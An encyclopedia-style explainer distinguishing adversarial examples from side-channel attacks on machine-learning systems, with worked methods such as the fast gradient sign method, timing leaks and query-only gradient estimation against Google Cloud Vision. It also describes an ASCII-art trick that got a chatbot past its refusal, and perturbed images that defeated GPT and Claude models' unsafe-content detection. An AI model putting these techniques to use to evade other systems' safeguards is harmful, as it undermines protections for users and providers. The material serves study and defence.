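# Adversarial Examples and Side-Channel Attacks on Machine Learning Systems: How the Two Are Told Apart

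## What adversarial examples, side channels and black-box access are

Adversarial examples and side-channel attacks are two ways an outsider can attack a machine learning system. An adversarial example is an input modified to make a trained model misclassify it or otherwise misbehave. A side-channel attack recovers a secret from observable effects of running a system, such as the time it takes or the power it draws, rather than from its intended output. Research on side channels developed in cryptography in the 1990s, while research on adversarial examples belongs to machine learning. The two are easy to confuse, partly because an attacker can sometimes carry out either one just by sending queries and observing the replies, and partly because both are sometimes called "black-box".

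### A model, its interface and its internals

A trained model is a function that turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close enough to the desired ones. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixel values of a photograph, computes a raw score (a logit) for each class, converts the logits into probabilities and returns the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary between "cat" and "dog" is the surface, in the space of all possible photographs, where the classifier's answer changes from one to the other. An attacker who wants a wrong answer has to change a picture so that it crosses this boundary.

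Most people who use a model have no access to its weights. They use it through an interface, which consists of the inputs the system is meant to accept and the outputs it is meant to return. The documented output is everything the provider says the system returns, such as a label alone, a label with scores, or a passage of text. The internals are the weights, the architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations), the intermediate values of each computation, and the design of the software that serves the model. Running the model also has undocumented effects. The computation takes a certain amount of time, the chip draws current and emits radiation, and packets of certain sizes cross a network. Such an effect is a side channel if it carries information about a secret.

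*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2 E2025, is the closest thing to a standard vocabulary for attacks on models. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior of a machine learning model" at deployment time. A testing sample is any input the model receives after training. An evasion attack uses adversarial examples against a deployed model. The glossary definition does not require the modification to be small or invisible, or the attacker to use any mathematics, although the body of the document usually refers to small changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system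 had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images.

The taxonomy also sorts attackers by what they know:

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the weights. Few real attackers are in that position, but the assumption lets developers test a defence against the worst case.
- A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge, sometimes none, and works through the interface that ordinary users have.
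- A grey-box attacker falls somewhere between, for example by knowing the architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data.

An attacker's capabilities are a separate matter. Vassilev and colleagues list six, including control over training data, control over the inputs at deployment, and query access (the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions). None of the six is the ability to time the machine or measure it with a probe. A threat model, which states what an attacker knows, can do, can observe and wants, therefore needs a separate entry for observation wherever side channels might matter.

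Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks on predictive models by the attacker's aim, which begins to show how adversarial examples differ from side channels. They recognise three kinds of violation. An availability breakdown stops other users from getting timely service, an integrity violation makes the system produce predictions that suit the attacker, and a privacy compromise releases restricted information. They classify evasion as an integrity violation. Side channels appear under privacy compromises, one level further down, as a technique for model extraction, which means recovering a model's weights or architecture without authorised access. Extraction counts as a privacy compromise because the field uses "privacy" to cover the confidentiality of the model as well as that of people's data. In this taxonomy, an attacker can extract a model by solving for the weights algebraically from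 the answers to queries, by using learning methods to choose informative queries, or by exploiting a side channel such as electromagnetic emissions.

An adversarial example is a kind of input, and a side channel is a route by which information leaves a system, so a single attack may use both. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker who has recovered the weights can then use the stronger white-box methods.

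### Side channels before machine learning

NIST's general glossary still defines side-channel attacks in terms of cryptography. Its *Side-Channel Attack* entry gives definitions from three publications, all describing an attack enabled by information leaking from a cryptosystem through characteristics such as timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. The machine learning taxonomy's glossary has a broader definition that covers any secret and the "non-functional characteristics" of any program, such as execution time and memory.

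The emphasis on cryptography is historical. In *Announce*, a December 1995 message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, Kocher (1995) reported that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a system took to process messages. The full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), described attacks on several of the most widely used public-key schemes, and noted that attacking a vulnerable system took little computation and often required only known ciphertext. The attacks left the mathematics of the schemes intact because they used running time, which is not part of the mathematical description of a cipher as a function from a message and a key to a ciphertext.

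A password checker can leak the password through its running time. *NIFuzz* (2025), a paper on estimating how much information programs leak, gives the example of a program that compares a guess with the stored password one character at a time and runs for longer the more leading characters are correct. Suppose the password has eight lower-case letters. There are 26⁸ possibilities, about 209 billion. An attacker with a precise clock can try the 26 options for the first letter, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the second, for at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. The program's proper output also reveals a little about the password, because every "wrong password" reply rules out one candidate. Nobody can repair this second leak, which *NIFuzz* calls a design necessity.

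*Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues, 2016) describes how the methods spread after Kocher. Attackers first targeted smart cards, holding the device and measuring its power draw or electromagnetic emissions. In the early 2000s the attacks reached the cloud, where malicious software on the same physical computer could time the processor's cache. From about 2010 researchers turned to smartphones and showed, for example, that an app could use the motion sensors to infer typing on the touchscreen.

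Spreitzer and colleagues do not count exploiting a software bug, such as a buffer overflow, as a side-channel attack, since it opens the main channel directly. They also exclude reading information that the main channel already carries. For example, phones used to broadcast the names of their preferred Wi-Fi networks in clear text, so collecting those names required no side channel. The smartphone example is more complicated because the app reads the accelerometer through the phone's official programming interface. The reading is a documented output of the sensor, but not of the keyboard, which is the target. An observation can therefore be classified as a side channel only with respect to a particular system.

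### A criterion in symbols

Suppose a system has a secret S, takes an input X, returns a documented output Y and gives off a trace T. A trace is one recorded measurement of a side channel during one run, such as the response time. For a trained model, S might be the weights, the identity of the model that answered, or another user's prompt.

An adversarial example needs only an input X that makes the output Y wrong. It doesn't involve S or T, so the attacker can already know every weight and have nothing left to discover or measure. Y is wrong if it fails a standard from outside the system, such as the label a person would give to the unmodified picture.

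A side channel exists when T tells something about S beyond what X and Y tell. Information theory has a compact way to write this:

I(S; T | X, Y) > 0

The left-hand side is conditional mutual information, the average drop in uncertainty about S, in bits, when someone who already knows X and Y learns T. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the secret S has the value s. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. H(S) is a lower bound on the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine S.

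Most of this has a published basis in quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that measures leaks in bits. *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (Backes and Köpf, 2008) models a cryptographic system as a function F from a key and a message to a result, and its side channel as a separate function f from the same key and message to an observation. The key, message, result and observation correspond to S, X, Y and T here. The words "beyond what X and Y tell" have their closest match in work on code meant to run in constant time. *Output-sensitive Information flow analysis* (2019) aims to check that the side-channel output leaks no more than the legal output does, and *Verifying constant time implementations* accepts timing variations as benign when they reveal no more than the public outputs. None of the three papers is about trained models.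 Using a model's weights in place of the key extends their work, though nothing in the mathematics requires S to be a key.

Suppose a service has two models, A and B. It picks one at random to use for each whole session and keeps its choice secret. Both models give the same label to a certain photograph, but A takes 10 milliseconds and B takes 20.

| Model running (S) | Label returned (Y) | Response time (T) |
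|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 10 ms |
| B | cat | 20 ms |

Before sending anything, the user has 1 bit of uncertainty about S. The label Y is the same in both rows, so it gives 0 bits of information about S. The response time T removes that uncertainty, so it gives 1 bit. There is no adversarial example here because the label is correct in both rows.

If network delays make the user mistake one model for the other one time in ten, a single measurement yields about 0.53 bits, and further measurements in the same session bring this closer to one bit. If the provider starts printing the model's name in every reply, Y gives the full bit and T adds nothing, so by this criterion there is no longer a side channel, even though the models still take 10 and 20 milliseconds. The criterion classifies how information leaks, not how much harm the leak does, and a leak through documented output can harm the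 provider as much as one through a side channel. If someone alters the photograph until both models answer "dog", the altered photograph is an adversarial example, and the timing still reveals which model answered.

Carefully chosen inputs don't by themselves indicate an adversarial example, because attackers also choose inputs to learn more through side channels. *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) describes this kind of attack. Each query splits the possible keys into groups that the attacker can tell apart by observation, and the attacker uses the result to choose the next query. With four possible keys, a query that separates {1, 2} from {3, 4}, followed by one that splits the remaining pair, finds any key in two steps. The inputs in such an attack may look very odd, but the system can answer every one correctly.

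The number of measurements an attacker can make matters as much as the ability to choose inputs. Backes and Köpf analysed a hardware circuit for exponentiation, an operation in some encryption schemes, against an attacker who could not see the messages. The first timing measurement revealed almost half of the information about the key. Each later measurement added less, but in the long run the whole key leaked. The usual countermeasure, message blinding, breaks the link between the running time and the message the attacker sent. They also found that blinding slowed the leak but did not stop it.

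The number of bits leaked is an average, however, and can mislead. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) reports an objection by Smith that mutual information suits a channel used many times, whereas an attacker may get only one observation or a few. Suppose a secret consists of 64 random bits. One trace always reveals 8 of them, while another reveals all 64 with probability one in eight and otherwise nothing. Both leak 8 bits on average, but the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one guess is 1 in 2⁵⁶ with the first and at least 1 in 8 with the second. Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, is based on the probability of a correct guess and would separate the two. The criterion above is enough to decide whether a side channel exists, but the number of bits is not enough to judge how dangerous it is.

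### Why an attack can be black-box and use a side channel

An attack can be both black-box and side-channel, because "black-box" describes what the attacker knows at the start and "side channel" describes how the attacker learns more. The user in the toy case knew only how to send the service a photograph, so the attack is black-box in NIST's sense. The user then learnt which model was running by timing the service, so it is also a side-channel attack. With that knowledge of the internals, the user could reasonably be called a grey-box attacker in any later attack.

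Many side-channel attacks are not black-box. Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows the full design and that only the key is secret. Backes and Köpf make this assumption explicit: their attacker knows the function f that links keys and messages to observations. In machine learning terms, this is a well-informed grey-box attacker. An attacker needs such knowledge to interpret observations. For example, a response time of 20 milliseconds is useful only to someone who has some idea which model takes 20 milliseconds. A black-box attacker has to find that link by experiment, for instance by timing a copy of each model.

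A black-box attack does not have to use a side channel. An attacker who sends pictures and reads labels until one comes back wrong uses only the model's inputs and outputs. An attacker who works out the model's weights from the scores in its documented output also uses only inputs and outputs, but does learn the model's internals. If a tester describes a result only as "black-box", readers therefore can't tell whether the internals stayed hidden.

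### The dispute over fault injection

The attackers described so far take measurements, but some also interfere with the system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe fault injection as the study of how systems behave under unusual stress, environmental or otherwise. In an attack, the stress might be a brief surge in a chip's supply voltage or an electromagnetic burst over one part of the chip, timed to cause a computing error. Specialists disagree on whether fault injection is a kind of side-channel attack.

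Several surveys distinguish fault injection from side-channel attacks. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) defines fault injection as pushing a device beyond its intended operating conditions. It notes that the laboratory set-ups differ accordingly, since the trigger signal sets off a fault in fault injection but starts a measurement in a side-channel attack. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) also distinguishes manipulating a device from exploiting its leakage. It describes attacks that combine the two, in which a fault weakens a countermeasure and an ordinary power measurement then succeeds.

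Others use "side-channel attack" for both observing a device and interfering with it. Spreitzer and colleagues distinguish passive side-channel attacks, in which the attacker observes, from active ones, in which the attacker influences the device through the side channel. *A Survey of Side-Channel Attacks in Context of Cache* (2023) uses the same terms, and *Memory Under Siege* (2025) lists fault injection among its five classes of side-channel attack on memory. NIST's machine learning taxonomy also tends towards this usage, perhaps unintentionally. Vassilev and colleagues cite Rowhammer there as an example of extraction by side channel, but their glossary defines it as a fault-injection attack, in which an unprivileged program disturbs neighbouring memory cells and so infers what they hold.

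The criterion in symbols settles part of this. A voltage surge that makes a chip skip its password check gives the attacker access but leaves no trace that carries information about S, so it is tampering, not a side channel. If the attacker disturbs the chip and then learns the key from its power draw, the power draw is a T like any other. The criterion does not settle the case where an attacker disturbs an encryption and deduces the key from the faulty ciphertext. The information arrives through Y, but Y has a value that the provider never said the system would return, and whether that counts as documented output is a matter of convention.

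In machine learning, it works better to use "side channel" narrowly, for what the attacker observes, and "fault injection" for what the attacker disturbs. For example, a fault in a stored weight could make a classifier mislabel an unmodified photograph. The photograph is not an adversarial example, and no secret has leaked. Calling this a side-channel attack would hide the fact that someone has altered the model, which a defender needs to know.

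## An image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the original to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and it returned "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.007. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern of changes doesn't resemble a gibbon, and GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The method only pushed the picture away from the correct label, without aiming for "gibbon".

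Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had coined the term a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after making AlexNet, another ImageNet classifier, label a series of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Attackers had fooled simpler classifiers before that, and NIST's taxonomy mentions work from 2004 on linear spam filters.

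### The smallest change that crosses a decision boundary

An image with m pixel values is a point in m-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label. A point can be far from the decision boundary in almost every direction but very close to it in a few, and an attacker looks for one of those few.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search as an optimisation problem. Given a picture x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, find the change r that solves

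minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The condition f(x + r) = l requires the classifier to give the changed picture the wrong label, l. The other condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so that the result is still a picture. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so the paper approximates it by minimizing a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss (its error score) for the label l, adjusting the weight until the classifier's answer changes to l.

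The limit on pixel values complicates the search, because many optimisation methods work badly when their steps are repeatedly cut short to stay within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid this by writing each new pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w instead. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is.

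"Smallest" depends on how one measures the change, and the field mostly uses three measures, called norms:

- L0 counts how many pixel values changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞, the max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The 0.007 in the panda case is measured in the L∞ norm. All three norms approximate what a person would notice, sometimes poorly. For example, shifting a finely striped picture sideways by one pixel is a large change under all three, though a person would hardly notice it.

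### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues had to run a fresh optimisation for each picture. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. J is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The method runs as follows:

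1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.
3. Keep only the sign of each number in the gradient, +1 or −1.
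4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the picture.
5. Clip any value that has left the valid range, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, spells out.

The attack uses only the signs of the gradient because an L∞ limit lets each pixel change by up to ε independently, and changing any pixel by less gives up some of the increase in loss. This is exactly true if the loss is linear, and roughly true if ε is small enough for a linear approximation to be fair. To get a particular wrong label t, an attacker can instead subtract ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t)), which lowers the loss for t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions.

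On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits readable to people. A shallow classifier mislabeled 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper maxout network mislabeled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Later attacks take many small steps instead of one large one. The most widely used, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the image back inside the allowed range of changes after each step.

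### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to small changes adding up across many dimensions. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "panda" and a negative one "gibbon". Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the score is +0.5. The attacker moves each pixel by 0.007 in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.007 × 0.01 = 0.00007, but 10,000 of them lower it by 0.7, from +0.5 to −0.2.

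In general, the score moves by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with n. In this example, ε = 0.005 would bring the score exactly to the boundary. With a million pixels and weights of the same size, ε = 0.00005 would be enough.

The direction of the change matters far more than its length. Here are three changes to the same picture, all with an L2 length of 0.7:

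| Change to the picture | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Typical movement of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.007, signs chosen to lower the score | 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| Every pixel by 0.007, signs chosen at random | 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.007 | about 0.007 |
| One pixel by 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.007 |

With random signs the contributions mostly cancel, which fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. The cancellation also explains why training on noisy pictures is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise added, and fast gradient sign examples still fooled the networks at least 86% of the time.

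Deep networks are not linear, so the linear account is a hypothesis for them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build networks to behave in nearly linear ways because such networks are easier to train. Their evidence was that the one-step attack works and that, as they gradually increased ε, the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches rather than the small isolated pockets Szegedy and colleagues had pictured. The linear account also helps to explain why different networks make the same mistake. On digits that both a deep maxout network and a shallow linear classifier got wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear type of network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes.

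### Where the error lies

In the panda case, the hardware and software work correctly. The input is an array of numbers in the permitted range, and the program multiplies and adds them as designed, then returns the label with the highest score. If the provider copied the same weights to a different chip or rewrote the serving software from scratch, the answer would still be "gibbon", barring rounding differences. The error is in the function the network learned, so fixing it requires changing that function.

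Training another network in the ordinary way may not protect against adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits for each of six models and tried them on the other five. Between 2% and 87.1% of the digits also fooled the other model, depending on the pair. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, helps more. It cut the maxout network's error on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

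The altered panda image was a valid input for the network, but nobody could have uploaded it through a website. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the researchers altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and the change was too small to show up in an ordinary 8-bit image. Saving the image as a normal picture file would therefore have erased the change. Later attackers used larger changes that survive being saved.

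Goodfellow and colleagues had the network's weights and computed the gradient for the panda attack from them, without measuring anything that a running system gave off. The attack therefore didn't use a side channel, though its dependence on the gradient, which is information about the network's internals, can make it look like a side-channel attack. With the weights already known, I(S; T | X, Y) is zero. An attacker who first had to recover the weights from the chip's power draw would be using a side channel. Attackers can also work without the gradient, using only the system's outputs.

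### Flaws, or features that people cannot see

Researchers disagree about why trained networks have this weakness. Many early explanations treated adversarial examples as accidents caused by too little data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns in the data that people cannot see.

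In their framework a feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

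A useful, non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its effect with a tiny change to the picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such features whenever they help.

The main experiment tests whether adversarial changes carry real information. Ilyas and colleagues took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each one slightly until a standard network gave it some other label. They then relabelled the picture to match, so a photograph that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs. When the new labels were chosen at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

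They also ran a harder version in which they gave each class a fixed wrong label, for example labelling all dogs "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then call ordinary dogs cats. The new network still labelled 43.7% of the test photographs correctly, so it must have learned something useful from changes that people cannot see. The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to find similar non-robust features.

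The online journal Distill published a set of replies, with an overview by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from quirks of one classifier, not from properties of the data. They do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing that works on ordinary pictures. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the altered pictures might contain faint traces of visible features that match the new labels, which could account for some of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the fixed-class version controls for this, because there the visible features point to the wrong class. That answer supports the 43.7% result more than the 63.3% one.

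The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ilyas and colleagues accept in a footnote that vulnerability can have other causes, and Nakkiran's examples show only that some adversarial examples are bugs. Researchers have not established how many are bugs and how many are features.

A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that very small networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, but they hesitated to extend the finding to practical systems. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, while noting that the field has no consensus.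 They showed that changing superposition changes robustness in toy models. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training reduces superposition, which is weaker evidence about the cause.

The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. The experiment used artificial data in which the researchers had chosen which features were robust, and the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

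### From wrong labels to misbehaviour

NIST's definition of an adversarial example covers "misbehavior" as well as misclassification, so it can include language models. A chatbot's reply usually has no single correct label, so it is judged by what the provider or user wants the model to do. A reply that gives instructions the provider has forbidden is misbehavior, even if every sentence in it is true.

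Text also needs a different measure of a small change, because an attacker can't add 0.007 to a word, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore check whether the altered text still means the same thing. NIST describes an attack in which a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the attacker drew the word in ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters. The two requests have the same meaning, so the distance between them is zero by this measure. The definition fits less well when someone writes a manipulative prompt from scratch, because there is no original to modify, but many people would still call that prompt an adversarial example.

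Models that accept both pictures and text can be attacked in the same way as the classifier in the panda case. Tiny changes to pixel values can make the model produce a false description or a wrong decision in words, rather than a wrong label.

### How robust the best models are in 2025 and 2026

GoogLeNet and the maxout networks are now of historical interest, but later classifiers have the same weakness. The usual reference for image classifiers is RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy robust models lose, counts 98 models in the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 track, the newest from 2024, and 30 in its ImageNet track. The ImageNet attacks may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, or four brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

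*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs and ranked them by their accuracy under a PGD attack. The lower eleven labeled between 69.6% and 79.1% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but only between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Each model lost between 28% and 49% of its correct answers to the attack. The other six classifiers ranked higher, so 53.6% is not the highest accuracy under attack. The eleven were all built to resist attacks, yet each mislabeled at least one in five of the unaltered photographs.

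Companies keep the weights of commercial multimodal models secret, so attackers compute gradients on public models and hope the altered picture also fools the commercial ones. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) used ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, to attack models that now have successors. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about 100 altered pictures, the strongest variant of the attack succeeded 82% of the time against Claude 3.5 and 75% against GPT-4o.

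Newer models fail in the same way. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested whether models could flag unsafe pictures in four categories. Altering the pictures cut GPT-5.5's average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably help. One altered picture fooled GPT-5.5 when it reasoned at length but not when it answered directly.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a newer altered panda that recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described as a dog. The researchers submitted their pictures through the ordinary browser interfaces. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used several public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to alter a portrait of a woman. When shown the original and altered portraits side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 described them as two different people.

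These success rates are not directly comparable to the RobustBench figures, because AutoAttack has full access to the model it attacks and the attacks on commercial models did not. An attacker who had the weights of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 could use the same altered images and also compute better ones, so the published rates are a lower limit on how vulnerable those models were.

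## Fooling the Google Cloud Vision service with queries alone

Google Cloud Vision is a commercial service that labels the pictures its customers send. For one photograph of skiers, its labels included "skiing" and "ski". Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, altered that photograph until the top label was "dog", with a score of 91%. No pixel value changed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is much larger than the panda's 0.007, but a person still sees skiers. The researchers had no access to the model's weights, architecture or training data. They only sent pictures and read the replies.

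The attack targeted the service's most general classifier, which had several thousand possible labels. Google had not published a list of them. Each reply contained at most ten labels, and the number varied by picture. Each label had a "confidence score", but the scores did not add up to one and seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. The attack added a dog to the labels for the altered photograph without removing the scenery, as the reply still included "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%.

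This was a targeted attack, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label, is easier. The team's December 2017 preprint, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, which the 2018 paper supersedes, also describes an untargeted attack on a picture of a rifle. In that attack, the team lowered the highest score of any label resembling "gun".

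The 2018 paper proves that the attack can work on a commercial system by showing one altered picture that fooled Cloud Vision, but it gives no success rate or query count for the service. Its statistics come from InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier. The team ran this classifier themselves and gave the attack only as much of its output as a commercial service might return.

### Estimating a gradient from returned scores

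The attack on the panda used the gradient, which Goodfellow and colleagues computed from the weights. An attacker without the weights can measure the gradient instead, by changing a pixel slightly and seeing how the score moves. The standard way is a central difference:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the score (or a loss computed from the scores), h is a small step, and eᵢ is a picture that is zero everywhere except at pixel value i. Suppose the score for "cat" is 0.802 when the attacker raises one pixel by 0.01 and 0.798 when they lower it by 0.01. Then the slope for that pixel is 0.004 / 0.02 = 0.2.

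Estimating the gradient takes two queries for each pixel value. A 224 by 224-pixel colour picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one full gradient requires 301,056 queries. An attacker who has the weights can get the same information from a single backward pass through the network. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) reported in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, one gradient takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, and an attack that moves in small steps may need hundreds of gradients.

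*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made the method practical for ImageNet classifiers. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function using its values but not its derivatives. At each step, the attack picks 128 pixel values at random, measures the slope for each and changes them straight away, so it never collects a full gradient. It also searches a smaller space by working out a 32-by-32-pixel pattern of changes and enlarging it to fit the picture. The small pattern has 3,072 values, compared with 268,203 for a full-size Inception-v3 input, so measuring every slope takes 6,144 queries instead of 536,406.

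On 150 ImageNet pictures, ZOO's untargeted attack on Inception-v3 succeeded 88.9% of the time. The researchers stopped each attempt after 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries. A white-box attack succeeded every time, with changes about a third as large. Targeted attacks took far more queries. In one, the researchers got the network to label a bagel a "grand piano", a label to which it had originally given a probability of 0.0006%. The first success came after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

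### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas and colleagues replaced single pixels with random patterns that cover the whole picture. Their method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimisation techniques that also need only function values. The estimate of the gradient is

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where P(y | x) is the score for the target label y, each uᵢ is a pattern of random noise, σ sets the strength of the noise, and n is the number of patterns. For each pattern, the attacker adds it to the picture, subtracts it from the picture, and queries both versions. A pattern that raises the score counts positively in the sum, and one that lowers it counts negatively.

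A two-pixel picture shows why this works. Suppose the true slopes of the score are 0.2 for the first pixel and −0.1 for the second. The pattern (1, 1) changes the score at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and multiplying the pattern by this rate gives a contribution of (0.1, 0.1). The pattern (1, −1) changes the score at a rate of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and contributes (0.3, −0.3). The average of the two contributions is (0.2, −0.1), which is the true gradient.

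Two patterns are enough to estimate the slopes for two pixels, but for InceptionV3 the team used only 25 patterns, or 50 noisy pictures, for each estimate of 268,203 slopes. The attack uses each estimate for one step of projected gradient descent. A single estimate is nearly at right angles to the true gradient (the cosine is roughly 0.01). The attack still makes progress because the errors in successive estimates point in unrelated directions and tend to cancel, while the small correct part adds up.

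Cloud Vision posed a further problem. It returned no score at all for "dog" when shown the skiers, so there was nothing to measure. The researchers therefore began from the other end:

1. Start with a photograph of a dog, which the service labels "dog".
2. Move the pixel values towards those of the skiing photograph, as far as possible while "dog" stays in the returned list.
3. Use NES to raise the score for "dog", which makes room for another move.
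4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel value is within the allowed distance of the skiing photograph and "dog" is the top label.

"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" also tests how the attack's performance on InceptionV3 depends on how much of the classifier's output the attacker can see. Every attack aimed for a randomly chosen target label and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05. The first two rows of the table cover 1,000 images each, and the last covers 100.

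| What the attacker can read | Success rate | Median queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

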